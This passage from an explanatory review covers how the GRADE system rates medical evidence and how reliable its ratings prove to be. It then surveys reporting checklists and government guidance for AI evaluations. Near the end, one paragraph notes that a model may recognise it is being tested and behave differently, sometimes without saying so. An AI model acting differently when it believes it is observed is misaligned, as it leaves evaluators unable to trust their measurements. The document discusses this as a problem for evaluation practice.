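| Two options known to be equally effective, one of which may be more harmful | High blood pressure in pregnancy | Use labetalol or nifedipine and avoid ACE inhibitors |
| A modest known benefit with a possible catastrophic harm | Testosterone for men with prostate cancer | Do not give it |

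In each situation, the panel would have little to regret if later research proved it wrong. If ACE inhibitors turned out to be safe in pregnancy, women would have lost nothing by taking an equally effective drug. MAGICapp's *When to make strong recommendations based upon low or very low confidence* gives a similar example from an actual guideline, which recommended against newer blood thinners such as rivaroxaban for women who were pregnant or planning to be. The evidence of harm to the baby was indirect, but other drugs seemed to work equally well.

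Except when life is at risk, the panel has good evidence about at least part of the choice. For example, it knows that whole-body scans produce false alarms and that testosterone helps men with a deficiency. The overall rating is low only because a panel takes the lowest rating among the critical outcomes, so these strong recommendations are less exceptional than they seem.

A strong recommendation based on weak evidence is harder to defend in a life-threatening situation, because the evidence may be poor on both benefits and harms. The panel that recommended oseltamivir for bird flu had only small case series, laboratory research and studies of seasonal flu. But as many as half the patients were dying, the suspected side effects were temporary, and the cost of treating sporadic cases was low. The same argument would not justify strongly recommending a toxic treatment with a remote chance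 of success, which many dying patients might reasonably refuse.

Panels can also stretch GRADE's allowance for serious threats to health. *Metformin in the management of antipsychotic-induced weight gain in adults with psychosis* relies partly on that allowance to defend its strong recommendations. Weight gain from antipsychotic drugs is serious, but it is hardly comparable to bleeding in the brain, where a patient cannot wait for better evidence. The panel's other argument, that almost all patients would accept an extra pill and some temporary stomach trouble to limit the weight gain, is more persuasive because researchers could check it by asking patients.

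### How often panels do it

GRADE's developers meant strong recommendations based on low-certainty evidence to be rare, but they were common at WHO. *World Health Organization recommendations are often strong based on low confidence* (2014) covers 456 recommendations from the 43 WHO guidelines between 2007 and 2012 that graded both certainty and strength. Of these recommendations, 289 were strong, and 160 of those (55%) were based on evidence of low or very low certainty.

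Alexander, Brito and colleagues, in *World Health Organization strong recommendations based on low-quality evidence*, then examined all 160 to see whether the panels had good reasons:

| Judgement | Recommendations | Share |
|---|---:|---:|
| Fitted one of the five accepted situations | 25 | 16% |
| Had better evidence than the panel's rating implied | 33 | 21% |
| Was a statement of good practice | 29 | 18% |
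| Should have been conditional | 73 | 46% |

The 55% figure therefore exaggerates the problem. In 33 cases, the panel had underrated its evidence, so the strong recommendation may have been justified. Another 29 were good practice statements, advice so clearly sensible that formally rating the evidence adds little. The remaining 73 are still a quarter of all the strong recommendations. For each of these, doctors may have treated a choice as settled when they should have discussed it with the patient.

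*A number of factors explain why WHO guideline developers make strong recommendations* (2015) reports interviews with panel members. Some doubted that conditional recommendations were worth making, or feared that governments and doctors would ignore them. Others mentioned politics, or felt sure of the benefits even though they had rated the certainty of the evidence as low. The interviewers attributed part of the problem to limited understanding of GRADE and suggested more training.

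Training would not remove panels' fear that their conditional recommendations will be ignored, and that fear has some basis. *Strong recommendations from low certainty evidence* cites research in which countries adopted WHO's strong recommendations more often than its conditional ones. A panel that wants a health ministry to act therefore has a reason to choose "strong" regardless of the evidence. But if panels regularly do this, ministries can no longer use the label to identify advice that is safe to adopt without further debate.

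Public health panels also make strong recommendations for reasons that fit the five situations poorly. *Addressing Challenges When Applying GRADE to Public Health Guidelines* describes recommendations for measures that people greatly need or already use widely and that have no known harm. WHO recommends, for example, investing in rural infrastructure so that health workers and their families have decent living conditions. Thin evidence on outcomes would be a strange reason to call this optional. But the investment is expensive, and a poor country might get more from spending the money on clinics.

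Critics are harsher about some medical societies. *Discordant and inappropriate discordant recommendations in consensus and evidence based guidelines* examines guidelines from two American cardiology organisations and the American Society of Clinical Oncology. When the evidence is too poor for what these societies call an evidence-based recommendation, their panels rely on expert consensus. Compared with evidence-based recommendations, consensus recommendations had 2.6 times the odds of being inappropriately strong in cardiology and 5.1 times the odds in oncology. The critics argue that the "consensus" label lets panels be less disciplined, and that patients may receive treatments they would have declined had they known how uncertain the benefits were.

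Other researchers have found far more of these recommendations acceptable. *Strong recommendations from low certainty evidence* covers eight national guidelines with 202 recommendations, and reports that 64% of the strong ones were based on evidence of low or very low certainty. Most of these fitted one of the five situations, although none of the guidelines mentioned this. *Comprehensive consideration of multiple determinants from evidence to recommendations in guidelines* judged 91 of 104 such recommendations appropriate in guidelines that used GRADE, but only 19 of 504 in guidelines on traditional Chinese medicine.

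The share judged appropriate in GRADE guidelines ranges from 16% at WHO to 88%. Some of this difference must reflect the guidelines, but some may come from the assessors, who had to decide what counts as life-threatening or catastrophic. Panels could settle much of the argument by adding one sentence to each recommendation that names the situation they relied on.

### Recommending a treatment only in research

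A treatment may look promising but have appreciable harms or costs and too little evidence for a panel to recommend it. Recommending against it may discourage the research needed to show whether it works, while recommending it may lead doctors to use it widely, which would give patients less reason to join a trial. Premature recommendations once led doctors to give pregnant women the hormone diethylstilbestrol to prevent miscarriage, and some of the children later developed cancer or infertility.

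The panel can instead recommend the treatment only in research. Andrews and colleagues set three conditions for this: the evidence is insufficient to support using the treatment, further research could greatly reduce the uncertainty, and that research would be worth its cost. The panel should specify the questions the research should answer and the outcomes it should measure. It can also recommend strongly against using the treatment outside a study. Britain's National Institute for Health and Clinical Excellence made only-in-research recommendations in eight of its first 95 appraisals of treatments and other health technologies.

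Panels can also decline to make a recommendation, but Andrews and colleagues discourage this because doctors must still advise their patients and will rarely study the evidence as thoroughly as the panel did. They make an exception for choices so personal that a typical patient's values are a poor guide. For example, adults with thalassaemia, an inherited blood disorder, may have to choose between lifelong transfusions and a transplant that could cure them but carries about a one-in-three risk of early death.

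## How GRADE was adopted and how reliable its ratings are

GRADE began in 2000 as an informal collaboration among people dissatisfied with the existing systems for grading evidence. In *High quality (certainty) evidence changes less often than low-quality evidence*, Djulbegovic, Ahmed and colleagues (2022) recall an appraisal of 106 such systems, none of which could distinguish good medical evidence from bad. The GRADE group published its own approach in *The BMJ* in 2004, followed by a series for clinicians in the same journal in 2008. In 2011 it began a much longer series for people who write reviews and guidelines.

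By 2018, over 100 organisations had endorsed or adopted GRADE, according to Alhazzani and Guyatt. These organisations included WHO, Cochrane, the American College of Physicians and UpToDate, an online reference work for doctors. The GRADE Working Group now counts more than 120 organisations in over 20 countries. The group has a network of training centres, and a committee of up to 12 members has set its policy since 2013. Users can produce the standard tables with GRADEpro software.

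### Adoption by guideline producers and by journals

A journal that endorses CONSORT is asking outside authors to change how they write, usually after their trial has ended, while an organisation that adopts GRADE is mostly making rules for its own staff and panels. It can train them, give them the software and refuse to issue a guideline that lacks the tables. Cochrane, for example, has required GRADE summary of findings tables in its reviews since 2013. GRADE users can also rate a trial from 1990 without anyone's cooperation, whereas a reporting checklist can improve only future reports.

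GRADE has been adopted more slowly where its use depends on journals. Siedler, Tangri and colleagues (2025), in *Certainty of evidence assessment in high-impact medical journals*, examined 1,023 systematic reviews published between 2013 and early 2024 in leading general medical journals. Only 346 (34%) rated the certainty of their evidence, although the share rose from 12.5% in 2014 to 54.3% in 2022. Of those 346 reviews, 89% used GRADE or a close adaptation, so GRADE has few serious competitors.

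The 120 organisations may not all apply GRADE well. The GRADE Working Group has published minimum requirements for claiming to use the method, such as considering every reason for rating up or down and presenting the results in evidence tables. It cites a 2020 study which found that guideline developers in the United States met such criteria inconsistently.

### Whether raters agree

If competent people rate the same evidence differently, their ratings depend partly on who is rating. The most favourable test of GRADE's reliability is in *The GRADE approach is reproducible in assessing the quality of evidence* (Mustafa, Santesso and colleagues, 2013). Ten research students and 15 members of the GRADE Working Group rated the evidence on 16 outcomes, first by overall impression and then with GRADE. On a scale where 0 is roughly the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, reliability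 rose from 0.31 to 0.66 among the students and from 0.27 to 0.72 among the members.

This is a large improvement, though some of it may have come from looking at the same evidence a second time. The figures also seem to describe the average of two people's ratings, which is more reliable than one person's. Mustafa and colleagues report reliabilities of 0.74 to 0.84 for three or four raters, which match the standard formula for averaging ratings. Applied to the two-person figures, that formula gives a reliability of about 0.49 for a single student and 0.56 for a single member.

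That would put the result close to those of other studies. *Assessing the Predictive Validity of Strength of Evidence Grades* (Gartlehner, Dobrescu and Evans, 2015), a larger study of whether the ratings predict anything, found a reliability of 0.56 among professional reviewers.

Hartling, Fernandes and colleagues (2012), in *From the Trenches*, had a worse experience with three of their own reviews. They used kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance:

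kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two raters agree on 60% of outcomes, and would have agreed on 40% by chance, kappa is 0.20 / 0.60, or 0.33. For overall certainty, Hartling and colleagues found a kappa of 0.44 in a review of treatments for bronchiolitis, a lung infection in infants, and only 0.18 in a review of pain relief for hip fractures. In the remaining review, on shoulder surgery, the raters agreed 58% of the time, but the researchers could not calculate kappa because one rater gave every outcome the same rating.

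Raters agreed poorly on imprecision in all three reviews, with kappas of about 0.2. Often there was no meta-analysis, so they had no combined confidence interval to judge. In some fields, nobody had established how large a difference would matter to patients. Raters also disagreed about the meaning of the lowest rating, "very low", which some gave only when there was no evidence at all. Better instructions could fix some of these problems, and a threshold chosen in advance, as Core GRADE requires, should help with imprecision.

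Berkman, Lohr and colleagues (2013), in *Interrater reliability of grading strength of evidence*, also found that agreement between reviewers depended on the kind of evidence they graded. Existing instructions seemed adequate for a set of randomised trials with a meta-analysis. But experienced reviewers could differ greatly when the evidence combined trials with observational studies, measured an outcome in several ways, or appeared to show no difference between treatments.

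Training helps raters agree, but trained raters still disagree. Dorneles, Stein and colleagues found that Brazilian researchers agreed more with each other, and with a standard answer, after an online course. In *CHIMERAS showed better inter-rater reliability and inter-consensus reliability than GRADE*, Wu, Chung and colleagues randomly assigned raters to training in either GRADE or their own rival system, CHIMERAS. The raters then assessed 100 Cochrane reviews. Reliability with GRADE was 0.38 for individuals and 0.52 for pairs who agreed on a joint rating, compared with 0.54 and 0.78 with CHIMERAS.

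Wu and colleagues were testing their own invention, which is a reason for caution. Their experiment also shows why agreement between raters doesn't establish that their ratings are correct. The GRADE raters judged 77% of the reviews to have low or very low certainty, while the CHIMERAS raters judged only 10% that way. At least one group must have been badly wrong about many of the reviews, and the reliability figures don't show which.

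### Whether high-certainty estimates hold up

A more demanding test is whether the ratings predict which estimates later research will support. Nobody knows the true effect of most treatments, so researchers have compared the estimates with later evidence instead.

Gartlehner and colleagues started from 50 bodies of evidence that Cochrane reviewers had rated as high certainty, each with more than eight randomised trials. They treated the full result of each as the truth. They then created 160 partial bodies of evidence by combining only the earliest few trials, then adding a few more. Two reviewers rated each of these without knowing the full result. An early estimate counted as stable if its size was similar to the final one and its statistical significance had not changed.

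In an earlier survey, 208 experts had said that at least 86% of high-certainty estimates should remain stable, and no more than 33% of those at the lowest level. By the strictest of three definitions of stability, the actual figures were 71% and 54%. Gartlehner and colleagues also calculated a C index, which is the probability that a randomly chosen estimate that held up had a higher rating than a randomly chosen one that did not, with ties counting as half. The C index was between 0.56 and 0.58, compared with 0.50 for chance.

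GRADE's poor result partly reflects the study's design. Every partial body of evidence came from a question that eventually had a high-certainty answer. Questions on which the early trials were misleading and the later ones contradictory would rarely have entered the sample, so the weak evidence in it was probably better than weak evidence in general. Ties also pull the C index towards 0.50, and a four-level scale produces many ties. The study is still good evidence against the experts' expectations. A reader who assumes that a very uncertain estimate will probably change is likely to be wrong about half the time, at least for questions like these.

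Djulbegovic and colleagues instead used real updates, comparing the original and updated versions of 207 Cochrane reviews. They found that the odds of a changed rating were 2.1 times as high for evidence in the bottom two levels as for the top two. This is roughly what one would hope for, although new trials usually add precision, which makes it easier for a rating to rise than to fall.

To test whether the estimates had also changed, Djulbegovic and colleagues divided the odds ratio in one version of a review by the odds ratio in the other, so that 1 means no change. Among the 33 reviews whose certainty rose from the bottom two levels to the top two, the average ratio was 1.02 (95% interval 0.74 to 1.39). Among the 16 whose certainty fell from the top two levels to the bottom two, it was also 1.02 (0.44 to 2.37). They concluded that current methods of appraisal urgently need refinement.

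This null result is ambiguous, partly because the interval for the 16 reviews is so wide that the typical odds ratio could have more than doubled or fallen by more than half. An average of 1 also shows only that the changes had no consistent direction. A low rating means that the estimate may be wrong in either direction, not that the treatment probably works less well than it seems. Errors in opposite directions cancel out in an average.

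The size of the changes, regardless of direction, is harder to reconcile with GRADE. The median change in the estimate was 1.12-fold where certainty rose, 1.21-fold where it fell, and 1.13-fold where it stayed the same, so a new rating did not clearly go with a bigger change. But reviewers may change a rating because the interval has narrowed, which can happen without changing the estimate.

*High certainty evidence is stable and trustworthy* (2024) compares the levels more directly, using 150 Cochrane reviews and their updates:

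| Certainty in the original review | Reviews | Same direction and statistical significance after the update |
|---|---:|---:|
| High | 29 | 93% |
| Moderate | 45 | 76% |
| Low | 48 | 65% |
| Very low | 28 | 75% |

High-certainty estimates were clearly more stable. They also changed less in size, by a median of 1.06-fold, compared with 1.12-fold to 1.33-fold at the lower levels. The study could not distinguish the stability of moderate, low and very low certainty estimates, but the groups were small. Only 28 reviews had very low certainty, so the 75% figure for that group has an interval of roughly 57% to 87%. The number of problems reviewers identified predicted stability better than the certainty label did. Estimates stayed the same in 93% of reviews with no problems, 75% with one, 68% with two and 62% with three.

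Stability is an imperfect proxy for truth in all these studies. An updated review normally includes the old trials as well as the new ones, so an estimate based on a large body of evidence will change less than one based on a small body, whether or not it is correct. An inconclusive result that stays inconclusive also counts as stable, which may explain why very low certainty did so well in the table. A bias that affects every study in the same way would produce a stable but wrong estimate.

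Even so, the results matter for how panels use the scale. Guyatt would normally allow strong recommendations at high or moderate certainty, so panels deciding whether to make one mainly need to distinguish moderate from low. In these data, though, the clearest difference is between high certainty and all the lower ratings.

### Objections and replies

Critics in nutrition and public health object that GRADE penalises them for studying questions that randomised trials can't easily answer. Few people would follow an assigned diet for 30 years, so much of what researchers know about diet and heart disease comes from observational studies, which normally start at low certainty. Alhazzani and Guyatt point out that this rating can be raised. No randomised trials have tested insulin for diabetic ketoacidosis (a life-threatening complication of diabetes), dialysis for terminal kidney failure or hip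 replacement for severe arthritis, yet GRADE would rate the certainty of evidence for all three as high because the benefits are so large, rapid and consistent.

This reply does not help nutrition researchers much, because the effect of a single food is usually far smaller than the effect of dialysis. Hartling and colleagues made a narrower complaint that is harder to dismiss. GRADE gave a simple comparison of patients before and after treatment the same starting rating as a careful study that followed patients forward and adjusted for confounding. Assessing each study with ROBINS-I avoids this problem, but Core GRADE does not use that tool.

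A better defence is that a shortage of trials does not make observational studies less confounded. If the evidence on a diet is weak, a rating of "low" is correct, and a panel can still recommend the diet if it is cheap and harmless. However, this defence works only if governments and doctors do not treat "low certainty" as a reason to do nothing.

Another objection is that GRADE's four labels hide the judgement behind them. Two bodies of evidence can both be rated "low", one because its trials were badly run and the other because its trials were small. The working group answers that reviewers must give their reasons, so that a reader who disagrees can see where. But Siedler and colleagues found that 22 of the 346 reviews with ratings did not mention any of the specific considerations behind them, and only 59% of the other 324 mentioned publication bias. A rating without reasons is easy to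 misuse, and a letter to *The BMJ* about Guyatt's introduction to Core GRADE complains that authors often use GRADE "to lend credibility to flawed clinical studies".

Rating evidence can take hours, although Alhazzani and Guyatt say that reviewers can do it easily once they have summarised the evidence. Minozzi, Cinquini and colleagues (2025), in *Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development, and Evaluation and Confidence in Network Meta-Analysis*, timed 13 people as they rated four network meta-analyses. The median time ranged from 160 minutes for one network to 481 minutes, or about eight hours, for another. Agreement ranged from 0.49 to 0.70. Guyatt responded to complaints about GRADE's complexity with Core GRADE, but it does not cover network meta-analyses.

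The working group discourages "modified GRADE" to limit inconsistent use, because it set out to replace a confusing variety of systems and does not want to create another. It invites critics to propose changes to the method instead of making their own versions.

### Versions for other fields and purposes

Some large organisations have made their own versions of GRADE. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality calls the lowest rating "insufficient" instead of "very low". Its adaptation was used in 100 of the 346 reviews in Siedler and colleagues' survey. The US Preventive Services Task Force, which advises on screening and prevention, borrows parts of GRADE but rates the evidence in two steps. It first judges the evidence on each question as convincing, adequate or inadequate, and then rates how certain it is about the overall net benefit.

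The GRADE Working Group has extended GRADE beyond treatments. For diagnostic tests, users rate their certainty about a test's accuracy. For reviews of qualitative research, such as interviews with patients, there is no effect to estimate, so the group defines certainty as how far a finding is "a reasonable representation of the phenomenon of interest". These extensions keep the four levels and the requirement to give reasons, but change what users rate.

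Other adaptations change how panels reach a decision without changing the evidence ratings. Cochrane lists an Evidence to Decision framework for environmental and occupational health among recent GRADE guidance. In 2026, the GRADE Working Group added planetary health after consulting 85 experts in a two-round Delphi process. Panels can now record whether an option has desirable or undesirable effects on climate, land, fresh water and other natural systems.

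The developers tried the new criterion on an existing guideline that had conditionally recommended that people continue to eat as much red meat as they already did. Applying it would have reversed the advice because producing the meat damages the environment, even though the evidence on health had not changed. A field with different priorities could therefore keep GRADE's way of rating evidence and write its own list of considerations for decisions, though its panels would have to agree on what belongs on the list.

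### Automating the ratings

Software could make ratings faster and more consistent. *Toward automating GRADE classification* (2025) tested a semi-automated tool on 115 Cochrane reviews. The tool's overall ratings matched those of human evaluators 63% of the time, with a kappa of 0.44. This agreement is as good as that between the best pair of human raters in *From the Trenches*, although the two studies used different reviews. The tool simplified the task by replacing some judgements with counts. For example, it assessed imprecision from the number of participants instead of the confidence interval.

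The working group is developing an official tool, GRADErater, which Sousa-Pinto, Marques-Cruz and colleagues (2026) describe in *AI-enabled GRADE*. They turned the official guidance into explicit decision rules for each reason to change a rating, had GRADE experts validate the rules, and built a first version that covers network meta-analyses as well as simple comparisons. The team plans to add generative AI later and to keep humans in charge of the result. The team is still evaluating the rules and the interface and has not published accuracy results. Written rules should at least make raters more consistent, because two people who enter the same information will get the same answer.

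However, they may not enter the same information. *GRADE Meets AI* (Guyatt, 2026) lists what a reviewer must still specify, including the exact question, the source of the baseline risk, the smallest difference that matters for each outcome, and how much of the evidence must come from flawed trials before the rating drops. Guyatt, whose group is building a separate tool for Core GRADE, wrote in January 2026 that no AI tool was yet trustworthy enough for widespread use.

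Companies are moving faster. In July 2026, HIT Consultant reported that OpenEvidence, which makes an AI search tool for doctors, had automated GRADE to rate evidence instantly during a patient's visit. More capable models will probably make fewer mistakes reading trials, but several items on Guyatt's list are choices about what matters to patients. A doctor who sees only an instant rating of "moderate" would not know how large a benefit the software had counted as important.

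## Reporting checklists already written for machine-learning evaluation

CONSORT needs the fewest changes when investigators randomise people and the treatment includes an AI system. Suppose a hospital randomly assigns half its patients to doctors who use software to read eye scans and half to doctors who do not. The random sequence, allocation concealment and flow diagram matter as much as in a drug trial. But the core checklist has no items written for software, which can change from month to month and may work only on certain kinds of scan.

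### Trials that randomise people

*Reporting guidelines for clinical trial reports for interventions involving artificial intelligence* (Liu, Cruz Rivera and colleagues, 2020) introduced CONSORT-AI, which adds 14 items for trials of AI to the 2010 CONSORT checklist. In May 2019, the US trial register listed 316 trials of AI, of which 62 were complete and only seven had published results. Liu and colleagues drew up 29 candidate items from these trials, an earlier review of AI in medical imaging and advice from experts.

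In a Delphi process, 103 people then scored each item's importance from 1 to 9, and 91 of them returned for a second round. They also suggested 12 items. At a two-day meeting in January 2020, 31 of the participants voted anonymously on all 41 items, and an item needed 80% of the vote to be included. This rule was stricter than the one the CONSORT Group used for its 2025 revision, which had no preset threshold.

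Six of the 14 items expand the core item on the treatment. Authors state which version of the algorithm they used, how they obtained its input data, what they did when the data were poor or missing, whether people had to handle the inputs and what expertise that required, what the software produced, and how its output affected decisions. Another item covers which inputs were eligible, separately from which patients were. For example, a trial might enrol everyone with diabetes but let the software read only sharp photographs. The software would then be less useful at a clinic where a quarter of the photographs are blurred, which a reader could not predict from the rules for patients alone.

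Reports of AI trials now contain most of what CONSORT-AI calls for, but probably not because of CONSORT-AI. *Concordance of randomised controlled trials for artificial intelligence interventions with the CONSORT-AI reporting guidelines* (Martindale et al., 2024) examined 65 trials and found a median concordance of 90%. Only ten of the reports mentioned using the extension, and only three of the 52 journals that published them endorsed or required it. The reports often omitted the algorithm's version, which is a problem because a hospital that buys the software later may get a different one.

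Other trials measure how AI affects people's work. Investigators give some participants access to an AI system, withhold it from the rest, and compare how well the two groups do a task. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a workshop paper, sets out 33 guidelines for such trials. It adapts them from existing standards in software engineering, economics, health research and psychology, without surveying experts in a Delphi process. It groups them under five principles: transparency and four kinds of validity, which concern whether the study measured the right thing, whether the AI caused the difference, whether the result applies elsewhere, and whether the statistics support it.

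Some of the guidelines deal with problems that are much worse in trials of AI than in trials of drugs. Participants in the control group can usually open a chatbot on their phones. Suppose AI raises the share of people who finish a task from 40% to 60%. If a quarter of the control group use it anyway, 45% of that group will finish, and the measured benefit will fall from 20 points to 15. Investigators should therefore monitor who uses the AI. They should also fix the model version, because the developer may update it during the trial.

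Unlike CONSORT, these guidelines set standards for conduct as well as reporting. For example, they set a significance threshold of 0.005 for new causal claims instead of the usual 0.05. Keeping an 80% chance of detecting an effect then requires about 70% more participants, which a small research group might not be able to afford. The paper also offers the guidelines as a rubric for judging finished studies. The CONSORT Group warns against scoring trials with its own checklist, since a bad trial can be well reported. That objection is weaker for a list that covers conduct, but anyone who added up the items would still have to decide how to weigh a serious flaw, such as a contaminated control group, against many minor strengths.

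Researchers also disagree about what to call the effect they measure. Many call it "uplift", but they use the word differently. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* finds that the research organisation RAND applies it to any improvement in human performance, while the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) applies it to bad actors carrying out harmful tasks. OpenAI has used it for the difference between one model and the next. A government that pooled "uplift" results without checking the definitions could average unrelated quantities.

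The US government may help to settle this. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announced a draft guide in November, and NIST is taking comments until February 22, 2027. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term that an executive order now requires US agencies to use for AI. According to NIH's *USG Policy for the use of Super Intelligence* (2026), the legal definition is otherwise the same.)

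### Checklists for research papers

Most evaluations of AI models randomise nobody, so much of CONSORT does not apply directly.

NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, has the most strongly enforced checklist. Joelle Pineau and colleagues introduced a reproducibility checklist there in 2019, and the organisers replaced it in 2021 with a broader one that also covers ethics and social impact. Authors answer each question with "yes", "no" or "not applicable" and briefly justify their answer. The questions include whether the abstract's claims match the results, whether the paper gives enough detail for others to reproduce the experiments, and whether it reports error bars and the computing power used. If a submission lacks the checklist, the conference rejects it without sending it to reviewers. Answering "no" is not in itself a reason for rejection, so authors have less reason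 to answer falsely.

This is a firmer rule than most leading medical journals had in 2014, but it has two gaps. The checklist has to suit every kind of paper, including pure theory, so its questions are general. An author can answer "yes" to the question about experimental details without having thought about which company hosted the model. The rule also applies only to people who want to publish at the conference, so it doesn't cover a developer that announces scores on its own website.

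REFORMS, which Kapoor, Cantrell and colleagues published in 2024, is a voluntary checklist of 32 questions with accompanying guidelines. Nineteen researchers from computer science, mathematics, medicine and the social sciences agreed on its contents. It is for scientists who use machine learning as a tool, for example to predict which patients will return to hospital. It is relevant to benchmarks mainly because it covers leakage, in which information from the test data gets into the training data and makes a model look more accurate than it is. The same thing happens when a language model has already seen a benchmark's answers on the internet.

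### Which model, and with what settings

Two newer proposals are closer to how people evaluate language models. McCaslin and colleagues (2025) wrote STREAM, a standard for reporting tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. They consulted 23 experts from governments, universities, civil society and AI companies, and supplied a three-page template. Its criteria fall into six areas and include how the results informed the developer's decisions, which CONSORT leaves out. STREAM is meant for system cards, which the NeurIPS rule does not cover, but developers are free to ignore it. It also excludes trials that randomise people, so a developer that also ran such a trial would need a second checklist.

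Gringras and Salahshoor (2026), in *Frontier Lag*, propose VERSIO-AI, a 13-item checklist for reporting which model an evaluator tested and how. They illustrate the need with an invented but realistic case. Researchers test GPT-4o mini, an old and cheap model, on medical diagnosis, with no reasoning mode, tools or web search. Their abstract concludes that language models fail at clinical diagnosis, and a newspaper reports that "AI" fails at it. The researchers have reported their result accurately, but a doctor who reads the headline in 2026 will probably apply it to much better systems.

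The model in a study may be weaker than readers imagine because a newer model has come out, the developer offered a stronger one at the same time, or the evaluator left useful settings off. Small handicaps can add up. Gringras and Salahshoor calculate that if each of nine choices leaves a model with 95% of its ability, all nine together leave it with 63%, and if each leaves 90%, only 39% remains. They assume that the choices act independently, which they admit is a simplification, since a good scaffold may partly make up for a weak setting elsewhere.

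VERSIO-AI is an add-on to other checklists. A team running a clinical trial would use it with CONSORT-AI, and a team building a clinical prediction tool would use it with TRIPOD-LLM, a checklist of 19 main items and 50 sub-items. It would be used alone only for the most common kind of study, in which researchers try a named model on some applied task, because none of the medical checklists covers that kind. This seems a sensible way to avoid writing another complete checklist.

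The proposal has much less agreement behind it than CONSORT-AI did. Two researchers wrote it, based on their own classification of settings, and opened it to public comment for 60 days. They want journal editors and reviewers to enforce it, and they want funders to require the disclosures as a condition of grants and to pay for access to better models. Paying for access matters because a paper that discloses its use of an outdated model still does not show whether a current one would have succeeded.

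### Registering the plan

None of these lists prevents an evaluator from trying several analyses and reporting the most flattering one. Carro, Burnell and colleagues, in *PREP-Eval v1.0*, address this with a protocol that runs from the first planning meeting to the final report. It has six phases:

1. setting goals and criteria for success
2. choosing the evaluation method and the analysis
3. writing the project plan and registering it in a time-stamped repository
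4. collecting data, starting with a pilot
5. analysing the data
6. drawing conclusions, explaining any departures from the plan and completing the registration

A customer-service company might register that it will test a chatbot on 400 past complaints, count a complaint as resolved only if a human reviewer agrees, and deploy the chatbot if it resolves at least 80%. If the chatbot resolves 74%, the company can still argue that 70% would have been a fairer standard, but readers will know that it changed the standard after seeing the result.

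The protocol is voluntary and draws on software testing, data mining and psychology. Carro and colleagues wrote it mainly for small and medium-sized teams without established procedures, and demonstrated it on six cases, including a choice between two face-recognition systems.

Registration is weaker protection for benchmarks than for trials. A trial takes months or years and leaves hospital records, so an investigator who registered it after seeing the results would run a considerable risk of being caught. An evaluator can run a public benchmark on a public model in an afternoon, look at the score, and register the plan the next day. Registration is more convincing when the evaluator does not yet have the model, or when someone else holds the tasks. PREP-Eval also lets evaluators adjust the analysis after a first look at the data. They must explain the change, but by then they already know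 which analysis favours them.

The international guidance on automated evaluations defines preregistration unusually strictly. Under its definition, evaluators review and approve both the experiments and drafts of the report before they start setting up the model. Drafting the report with blanks for the numbers would make it harder to omit an embarrassing result later.

### Guidance from governments

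NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) drafted voluntary guidance on benchmarks, AI 800-2, for technical staff at organisations that develop, buy or independently test AI. It has three groups of practices: defining objectives and choosing benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results. Only the third group resembles CONSORT, because the other two give advice on how to do the work. The comment period closed on March 31, 2026, but international guidance published in July still linked to the draft.

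That guidance comes from a network of government bodies from nine countries and the European Union. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) describes a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, where members and companies discussed which practices they could agree on. According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the network completed its first guidance document in time for a meeting in Seoul in July 2026.

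The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* is for outside evaluators who run existing benchmarks with automatic grading. It leaves out agents, trials with people and the interpretation of results. Within those limits, it is quite specific about what to record:

- the version of the model and the company that hosts it
- the prompts, temperature and reasoning effort
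- whether the developer's safeguards were on
- how many attempts the model had, and how the evaluator combined them into a score
- the exact version of the evaluation code
- full logs of the model's answers and of any AI grader's judgements

Evaluators should also label each log as a debugging run, a development run or the final test. Without labels, an evaluator could run a benchmark five times, call the first four "debugging", and report the fifth. For the same reason, they should record the settings they tried and discarded.

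The most useful practice in the document is separating the tasks used for tuning from those used for the final score. An evaluator who tries 20 prompts on the same questions and reports the best result will overstate the model's ability, because the best prompt will have done well partly by luck. The network suggests looking closely at two to five tasks, tuning on 70% to 80% of the total, and keeping the rest unseen until the end.

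With these percentages, the final test on GPQA-Diamond would use only about 40 to 60 of its 198 questions. For a model that gets 80% right, the margin of error would be about 11 percentage points on 50 questions, compared with less than six on the full set. The network presents the percentages as a rule of thumb, and an evaluator with a small benchmark might do better to tune on a different set of similar questions.

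The closest thing to a government requirement is the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. According to the network's document, the code requires evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. But signing the code is voluntary, and those three terms don't specify what a report should contain.

### CONSORT's items and their benchmark counterparts

Most of CONSORT's items have a reasonable counterpart in benchmark evaluation:

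| In a trial report | In a benchmark report | Match |
|---|---|---|
| Who could take part | Which tasks the evaluator used, and how they chose them | Close |
| The treatment, as staff delivered it | Model version, host, prompt, tools, reasoning effort and safeguards | Close |
| The comparison treatment | The rival model or human baseline, with its own settings and budget | Close |
| The primary outcome | The scoring rule and number of attempts | Close |
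| Sample size | Number of tasks and repeated runs | Close |
| Participant flow | Tasks started, completed, dropped and rerun | Close |
| Effect, with confidence interval | Difference between scores, with confidence interval | Close |
| Conflicts of interest | The evaluator's ties to the developer | Close |
| Registration and protocol | A time-stamped plan | Weaker, because nobody can easily check that it came first |
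| Blinding | Graders who do not know which model wrote an answer | Partial |
| Random sequence and allocation concealment | Usually none | None |
| No item | Whether the model has trained on the tasks | New |

Benchmarks have no counterpart to random assignment and don't need one, because two models can attempt the same tasks. Neither model gets an easier set unless someone drops tasks. The closest equivalent to opening a trial's sealed assignment envelope early is a model having seen the answers, or an evaluator having tuned prompts on the final questions.

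Blinding graders makes sense when people or language models judge the answers, since they may favour a familiar style. But a model taking a benchmark may also infer from the wording of a task that it is being tested, and behave differently from how it would with a customer, which blinding graders cannot prevent. The network asks evaluators to report any output that mentions a possible test, and warns that a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

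Confidence intervals carry over well. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from the Canadian government department ISED, gives the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly. The 95% interval runs from 74% to 89%, so a rival that scores 87 may not really be better. ISED reasons that the two models' intervals overlap. CONSORT instead calls for an interval on the difference between the two results, which is even more useful for benchmarks because both models answered the same questions.

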